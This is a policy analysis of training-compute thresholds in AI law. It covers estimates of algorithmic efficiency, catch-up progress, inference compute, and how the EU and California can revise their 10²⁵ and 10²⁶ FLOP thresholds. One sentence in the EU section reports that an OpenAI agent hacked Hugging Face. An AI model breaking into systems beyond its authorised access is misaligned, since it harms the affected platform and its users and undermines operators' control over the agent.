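
Here k is the effect of more compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because Meta trained the models within a generation by the same recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most able models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

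The yearly factor depends heavily on k. It is about 4 with the value from Llama 2 alone (0.20) and about 20 with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range for the factor is 1 to 50. The study bases its conversion of ability into compute for the whole field on twelve models from one company.

They left out distilled models because a distilled model's final training run does not include the compute that went into its teacher. For a legal count that also omits the teacher's compute, this exclusion is suitable only if the regulator is interested in the leading developers, because few of their best models had a stronger teacher.

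### Catching up with the leaders

A government worried about the spread of dangerous abilities needs to know how soon others can cheaply reproduce what one developer has achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

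*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines a dozen levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them, and draws a line through them. The slopes of these lines range from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of about 30,000. Their weighted average is 57 and their median is 16.

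The factor of 30,000 comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by the available estimates. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, so the factor mostly reflects how inefficient Grok 3 was. The post's author repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B after a commenter objected to their influence. The average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. MIRI's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

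Followers should catch up faster than the leaders advance, because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the leaders' outputs. This training, called distillation, helps the leaders much less, since a developer cannot use its best model as a teacher to go far beyond that model.

Part of the measured gain also comes from shifting work from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 40-fold per year. But the newer model costs more to use, because it reasons at length before answering and so writes many more tokens at a similar price per token.

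### One dataset, two rates

The choice of models can affect the estimate more than the statistical method does. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer. Between the first and last of their three periods, improvements shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was around 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics benchmark, the shared gain between the same periods was 11-fold.

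They also tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach a fixed, rather low score. It fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the roughly two years of data, these are reductions of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, close to the benchmark study's results and the higher figure from MIRI. Both rates come from the same data and test, and differ only in which developers are included.

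Efficiency also varies widely among models released at the same time. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At the average improvement of 3.5 times a year, that gap equals three years of progress. Microsoft's models appear to use compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, which excludes the stronger models that wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency is probably uncounted compute.

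For the best models of each period, the study attributes 80 to 90% of performance to compute. This share may be too high. The study reports that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, better methods account for more of the performance than the study found.

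### Removing one improvement at a time

These studies all observe models that other people built for other purposes. In an ablation experiment, researchers instead train their own models, remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to perform as well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for many of the past decade's improvements and could explain surprisingly little of the progress that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

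In small models, most individual algorithmic changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold saving, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer used in today's language models. The actual combined saving was only 7.9-fold, because some of the gains overlap.

However, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, an early transformer's advantage is 352-fold. At that scale, a better balance between parameters and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains reduce the compute needed by a factor of about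 3,360, or 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. The transformer and the better balance, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress from new inventions came from using more compute with two of them. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the whole period. The weak point is that the 352-fold advantage was extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The study also relied on other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts models and did not test the effect of better data.

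Measured gains in effective compute depend on which older method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Each needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer, and because that factor stays constant, the series shows no progress relative to transformers. Relative to LSTMs, the same models improve by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size. A law that used effective compute would therefore have to specify a reference method as well as a reference date, and its threshold would vary with the choice.

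A September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a typical open model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public text collection from each year, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is about a third of the product of the two separate gains.

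Better data may help small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas very large models can tolerate it and need the quantity. The benefit of better data would then shrink with scale, unlike the transformer's, which grows. Neither experiment can show which effect is larger in regulated models, because both used at most a ten-thousandth of 10²³ FLOP, the lowest general figure in European or American rules.

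### What the estimates measure

| Study | What became cheaper to reach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | scores on easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training loss, compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | depends on scale |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
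| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, shared methods only, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | 4.4 in mathematics |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ability of leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | any model's index score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

The figures are higher in studies that count more kinds of improvement. The studies at the top of the table exclude post-training and use small models or old data, while those at the bottom include some post-training, reasoning and, in the last row, distillation. Developers of newer models also tune them to the benchmarks or train them on text that contains the answers, which makes these models look more efficient than they are.

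Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute. It also describes that rate as hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. A threefold yearly gain would make them about 700 times as efficient. One of the essay's direct comparisons also gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the same training compute, and the trend between them works out to a gain of 2 to 5 times per year.

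For the leading models, a reasonable working estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, but this range is not a measurement. The rate is almost certainly higher for followers who can learn from the leaders' models, but an estimate like a factor of 60 a year depends too much on a few unusual models to use in a rule.

### Post-training and GPT-5

Post-training has become a major source of progress, but the estimates capture it poorly because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's essay lists studies in which a single post-training technique improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. It also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. As the R1-Zero case showed, a developer can achieve such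 gains while adding little to total compute.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of how better algorithms can distort a ranking of models by compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact totals are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

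On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With their average value of k, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to close that gap. The values of k from individual Llama generations give estimates from 16 to about 100 times. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

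This also makes the growth of the largest runs harder to predict. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. If officials had raised a threshold in step with that pattern, they would have exempted OpenAI's best model.

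### Reasoning when the model is used

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The user may get a much better result, even though the model's training compute has not changed.

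*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If the two weights were equal, using ten times as much inference compute would offset using a tenth as much training compute. The measure reflects a real trade-off, but someone would have to set the weights, and the right ones probably depend on the task, since a mathematical proof benefits more from long reasoning than a question of fact does.

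How much this matters for safety is open to dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses each model's highest reasoning setting and defends the choice on the grounds that a single task is cheap. In one study it cites, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal with a modest budget can afford the longest reasoning available, so the model's ability to do the task matters more than the price. The commenter replied that inference cost is significant for the hardest economically valuable tasks, and that training compute alone no longer represents what an ability costs.

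Both can be right about their own cases. For a threshold meant to guard against misuse, the cautious approach is to judge a model by what it can do at its highest reasoning setting. Judged this way, models reach a given ability with less training compute, so a threshold that was correct for models that answer at once is too high for models that reason.

### The same threshold three years later

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and this is the right level on the day the law takes effect. The right level three years later depends on the threshold's purpose.

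| Purpose | Assumption | Threshold after three years | Rent at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep catching the same ability | efficiency rises 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $6 million |
| Keep catching the same ability | efficiency rises 6 times a year | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.7 million |
| Catch only the largest runs | the largest runs grow 5 times a year | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | $20 billion |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the growth rate of five for the most compute-intensive models. The last column assumes H100 chips running in BF16 at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP costs $160 million.

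Researchers disagree over whether the efficiency rate is three or six, which changes the result by a factor of eight. The choice of the threshold's purpose changes it by a factor of 3,400 at the lower rate and 27,000 at the higher one. Legislators can leave the efficiency estimate to experts, but they have to choose the purpose themselves, and neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act clearly chose one. The order describes dangerous abilities, which implies a falling threshold. The AI Act refers to the most advanced models, which implies a rising one, but this conflicts with its label of systemic risk because a model does not become less risky when a larger one exists.

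A fixed-capability threshold soon becomes hard to administer. At $6 million, it covers many companies that do no frontier work, and at $0.7 million it covers well-funded university groups. Dividing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by six each year would bring it to 4.6 × 10²² after three years, below the 10²³ at which the European Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose.

The table may be too optimistic. A threshold aimed at an ability has to cover everyone who reaches it, including those who learned from a leader's model, so the relevant rate is that of catch-up progress. At MIRI's central estimate of 20 times a year, 10²⁶ would fall to 1.25 × 10²² after three years, or about $20,000 of rented computing. Two years of noisy data are too little to extrapolate that far, but *The Closing Window* (2026) draws the same conclusion from estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. As efficiency improves,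 governments must lower the threshold, and training moves to clusters too small for them to monitor. Regulation through compute would no longer work if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A frontier-relative threshold avoids that burden, but the models it exempts become more capable every year. Leading developers' effective compute grows by the product of the growth in training compute and the growth in efficiency, which is 15 times a year if efficiency triples annually. After three years, a model trained with just under 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have about 3,400 times the effective compute of a model at the original threshold, yet its developer would have no duties under the rule. Such a rule is defensible if its purpose is to have somebody examine new abilities when they first appear, but it does not protect against the same abilities later,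 when they are cheap to develop.

The leaders may also gain more from new methods than others do. If the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues hold at larger scales, the most valuable improvements save the most in the largest runs. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest past advances also took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress. New abilities would then still appear first in very large runs, which can be identified by counting operations, and how soon everyone else got them would depend on the catch-up rate.

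If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then after three years a threshold left at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss every model that has the abilities it was written for but was trained with between 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept growing, the threshold would also cover models trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used in those runs.

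## 2024–2026: who may change a threshold, and how

Legislators in the EU and California expected their thresholds to go out of date and provided procedures for changing them. By late November 2026, the EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP and California's was still 10²⁶. The European Commission can change the EU threshold but has no deadline for doing so. California's officials must give advice on the state's threshold every year, but they can't change it themselves.

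### The EU's delegated acts

As a rule, only new legislation can change the EU AI Act. The European Commission says it can adapt some parts itself, such as the list of high-risk uses of AI and the threshold for systemic risk. It must review the list every year, but the threshold has no such timetable. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is.

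Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. These can justify moving it in opposite directions, but the phrase "state of the art" suggests a threshold that follows the leading models, which in practice has meant a higher number.

The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure that amends less essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Commission's *Article 97*, the online text of the provision on these acts, sets out the steps. The Commission first consults experts from each member state. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time,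 or sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but not rewrite it. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so one or two governments cannot block an act on their own. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, although acts already in force would stay valid. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

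The three to six months matter because the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, Erben and colleagues estimate. That is a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in three months and 2 to 2.2 in six, so a threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it would be somewhat too low by the time it applied.

### Changing the count instead of the number

Article 51(3) covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. It probably doesn't allow the Commission to replace floating-point operations with another unit, such as dollars or operations of any kind, because that would change what the threshold measures. Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate the compute and energy figures in a model's technical documentation. That could make one counting method binding, at least for the documentation.

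So far the European Commission has put its rules for counting compute in guidelines, which it can revise at any time and which neither Parliament nor the Council can veto. It published a draft for consultation in April 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields, and issued the final text that July. Between the two versions, it apparently changed its mind about whether a student model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher.

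For some models, a decision about what counts toward training compute matters more than the threshold in the Act. In the earlier example of a student model with a closed teacher, counting the teacher's training raised the student's total twelvefold, while raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would be only a tenfold change. The EU has strict safeguards for changing the threshold but hardly any for changing what goes into the count, although a developer could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

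The remaining route is ordinary legislation, which can change both. It is sometimes quick. The Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament and Council law that simplifies parts of the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal.

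The omnibus amended Article 97 to give the Commission additional powers to adopt delegated acts, but did not change the threshold in Article 51. It also kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 with the 10²⁵ threshold in place.

### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

The Commission had been considering an update for more than a year by then. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and the two stayed separate.

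LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note, which MLex had seen, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria the Commission uses to designate individual models as posing systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although he expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. In late November, the edition of the Act on the Commission's website, which includes changes up to 27 July, still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

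The veto period can't have caused this delay, because it starts only after the Commission adopts an act. Sixteen months after Bertuzzi's first report, the Commission had been considering one threshold for about twice as long as the EU took to pass the omnibus.

The urgency of the change depends partly on how many models the threshold covers, and the available figures are poor. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's data put the number above 30 in May 2026. This report is second-hand and carries a label warning that the evidence is weak. Erben and colleagues had forecast the cumulative number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models, so a count of just over 30 would be near the bottom. The count could also be too low, since developers rarely publish their training compute and outsiders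 may miss some models.

Erben and colleagues worried that hundreds of models would overwhelm the regulator. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would be little more than one person per model for 30 models, or about two to four per model for the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues consider the right number.

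This argument for raising the threshold is weaker than it seems, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their own models and the unit can choose which ones to examine more closely. A threshold that is too low therefore burdens developers more than it does the Commission. France and Germany's argument is about that burden on developers, but it would justify exempting only models that pose little risk.

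The timing may also have made the Commission more cautious. Stan notes that the enforcement powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A higher threshold would have removed duties from some large models just as the hack had given the public a reason to worry about them.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California Department of Technology lists the act's definitions on its website. A "frontier model" is trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A "frontier developer" trains such a model, and a "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in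 revenue in the previous calendar year. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers.

By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the department must recommend to the state legislature whether and how to update these three definitions. It can propose changes to the counting rules and the revenue limit as well as the number of operations. Its remit is therefore broader than the Commission's under Article 51(3), but the definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

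The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also states the purpose of its threshold more clearly than the AI Act does. The department has to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which makes the threshold frontier-relative. The law's findings acknowledge that models this leaves out, such as those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

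The department must weigh several factors:

- similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies
- whether a developer can know before training or deployment that the definition applies
- how simple that decision is
- whether outsiders can verify it

The last three factors favour a count of operations over ability tests or any number that depends on what a competitor trains next. Only the first factor mentions risk, and it concerns thresholds that others have set. The department could also consider risk as part of the "recent evidence and developments" it has to assess, but the law mostly requires it to consider whether a definition is practical.

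The department also has to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53. That could be difficult because the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would take costs from companies' accounts and tax returns, which are complete only after the money is spent. The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 would be even harder for outsiders to verify. If Congress adopted either approach, the department would have to decide whether matching the federal definition mattered more than its other criteria.

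Consistency between states is also a concern. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an essay from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that five or ten more states with their own definitions would make compliance much more complicated. New York's amended RAISE Act now uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. If California's legislature followed a recommendation to raise its threshold, the two would differ again unless New York made the same change.

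### From regulation to advice

California could have had a faster procedure. Under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with the department's yearly report, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

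Requiring a legislative vote to change the threshold protects developers from an official who might otherwise extend the law to them, but it makes the threshold slow to change. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. If its recommendation reached the legislature on 1 January 2027 and a bill passed later that year, the change would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, they would become 9 to 13 times larger over those 19 months.

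As of August 2026, California's official register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. It listed a due date every January until 2039. The department has said it may publish all the comments it received, with the senders' names. Outsiders could then see which developers asked for a higher threshold and compare their arguments with the department's recommendation.

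The governor can start a change outside this cycle. In September 2026, Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. They reported in two months, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their proposals include independent testing during training and a power to limit the use of AI to design its successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That quantity would need a new definition, because the compute an AI system uses to run experiments may never be counted in a model's training total. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, so they may receive the proposals before the department's first report.

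### When one company fine-tunes another's model

SB 53's definitions leave it unclear what happens when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) argues that the law's effect depends on how officials define terms such as "frontier model".

Suppose a company publishes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a carmaker fine-tunes it using 10²² more. The modified model is a frontier model because its total includes the original training run. It is less clear whether the carmaker is a frontier developer. The law requires that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications of a frontier model. On the natural reading, the carmaker has used only 10²² operations, so it has no duties. But a lawyer could argue that the technical specifications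 include the original run, whoever carried it out. If that argument succeeded and the carmaker's revenue was above $500 million, it would be a large frontier developer.

The second reading would impose duties on thousands of companies that do little more than adapt a model, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. The first reading could leave some frontier models exempt. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

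The Commission's guidelines would cover this case, since the amounts are large enough to meet the EU threshold. The second company used half as much compute as the original training run, more than the third that makes a modifier a provider, and its total would include the first company's run. California could adopt a similar rule, making a company responsible for the full total once it adds a set fraction of the original training compute. The carmaker would remain exempt, as it added less than a ten-thousandth. The department may recommend this rule because it concerns the definition of a frontier developer.

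The table compares the four routes for changing a threshold or the rules for counting towards it.

| Route | Who proposes a change | Who can stop it | Time | Number | Counting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act under Article 51(3) | Commission | Parliament or Council | usually 3 to 6 months after adoption | yes | probably not |
| EU guidelines | Commission | nobody in advance, the Court of Justice later | 3 months from draft to final text in 2025 | no | yes, but not binding |
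| EU legislation | Commission | Parliament or Council | 8 months for the omnibus | yes | yes |
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology, yearly | legislature or governor | about a year after the recommendation | yes | yes |

### A higher number, and how to keep it current

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that 10²⁵ covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If abilities later spread to smaller models, they would deal with this mainly through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

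A single tenfold increase would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth if training compute rises four- to fivefold a year. If 10²⁵ was right when the Act entered into force in August 2024, 10²⁶ would have been right in early 2026, and the equivalent by November would have been between 2.3 and 3.7 × 10²⁶. The increase would bring the EU's number in line with California's and New York's, but the thresholds would still differ because the EU counts only floating-point operations and includes those used to generate private synthetic data.

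Erben and colleagues discuss three ways to keep the threshold current. One is to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold could then change without a new act each time, but the regulator would need to know how large that run was. The estimates already discussed range from just over 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a tenth could be anywhere from just over 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

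Developers could also influence such a threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced a very large run would raise the threshold and free its own smaller models from duties. A developer planning a run just above the threshold could not tell whether it would still be covered when the run ended, because that would depend on its competitors. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption linked to open models would have created the same uncertainty. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general growth trend of the largest runs instead of a single run, which is harder to manipulate and easier to predict. In the EU, either version raises a legal doubt, because Parliament and the Council could object to the formula once but not to any later increase under it.

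Another option is to review the threshold at fixed intervals. Erben and colleagues' summary suggests two reviews a year, which would consider how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how far algorithms have improved. Casper and colleagues urge updates every three or six months. Since growth continues between reviews, the regulator would have to set each threshold for the end of the period, which means allowing for a doubling if the period is six months.

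Updating the threshold every quarter would achieve little. In three months, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, which is roughly the average gap between the two methods of estimating a model's compute. A regulator would be adjusting the threshold by less than the uncertainty in many of the totals it applies to. Half-yearly updates would correct for more growth, but they would barely fit within the EU's procedure. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months, one update would enter into force just as the Commission was ready to adopt the next.

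In the main chapter of the same study, the preferred option is continuous assessment by a dedicated expert body. Its staff would build up experience and could respond to a breakthrough at any time. They could also gather evidence that outsiders lack, and Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could fund their own ablation studies of algorithmic efficiency. But developers would have less warning of a change, and a company could try to influence the threshold by revealing an ability it had no intention of releasing. Continuous assessment is compatible with the half-yearly reviews if the body watches developments all year but normally proposes a new threshold only twice a year.

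All three options assume that compute still identifies the leading models. Erben and colleagues write that it would not if developers kept reusing similar base models and improving them with post-training that adds little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but GPT-5, which OpenAI very likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, now looks like a partial example. In such a period, a threshold that rose automatically with the earlier trend would become less useful, while an expert body could at least recommend leaving the threshold unchanged.

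### Models in training when the number changes

Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months. If runs start at random times and reviews take place every six months, a two-month run has a one-in-three chance of including a review date, and a six-month run always includes one. With quarterly reviews, the chance for a two-month run rises to two in three, and any run of three months or more includes at least one review date.

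Changing a threshold during a training run matters mostly when the threshold falls. If a developer planned a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a threshold of 10²⁶, and the threshold dropped to 5 × 10²⁵ halfway through, the developer would take on duties it hadn't planned for. Had it known, it might have chosen a smaller model or started its security work earlier. When the threshold rises, a developer in the middle of a run may lose duties and has no reason to object.

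A regulator could therefore apply increases at once and reductions only to runs that start after it announces them. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they decide how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training begins. The threshold in force on the day of notification could apply to the whole run, so the developer would know its status in advance.

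Fixed dates also let developers time their actions around a change. A developer that expects the threshold to rise in January could delay releasing a model it finished in December, and one that expects it to fall could give notice of a large training run early to keep the old threshold. The delay does limited harm, because the model would be exempt a few weeks later anyway and the developer loses those weeks of sales. Early notice is a more serious problem, but requiring the run to begin within, say, six weeks would limit it, since few developers can keep enough chips free for a large run just in case.

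Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range in which they expect the threshold to move. The Commission could go further and set a schedule in one delegated act, for example starting at 10²⁶ FLOP and doubling every six months for two years. Parliament and the Council would have one opportunity to object to the whole schedule, and developers could plan around known thresholds. If training runs grew more slowly than expected, the later increases would exempt models that should remain covered, and cancelling them would require another delegated act. The Commission could start that process as soon as it saw growth slowing, and designate individual models in the meantime.

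## Proposals to lower, supplement or replace the operation count

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a lead author on the 2020 scaling laws study, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, and in many cases far less. AI developers usually keep such figures secret. 机器之心, which covers AI research for Chinese readers, reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

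Three American states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Illinois joined California and New York in July 2026 with a law that also requires yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The article cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those projections presumably assume that the leading developers will keep enlarging their training runs. McCandlish's claim casts doubt on that assumption for at least one of those developers.

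### What the claim counts

These laws count more than a single training run. California's SB 53, for example, also counts later training. If Anthropic pre-trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then used 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, each run would be below 10²⁶, but the model's total under SB 53 would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, repeats the claim and also mentions no accounting method.

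The method probably matters only for models just below the threshold. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need four times that much compute in post-training to reach 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train any larger teacher model, which could raise the total much further, but none of the three states counts this.

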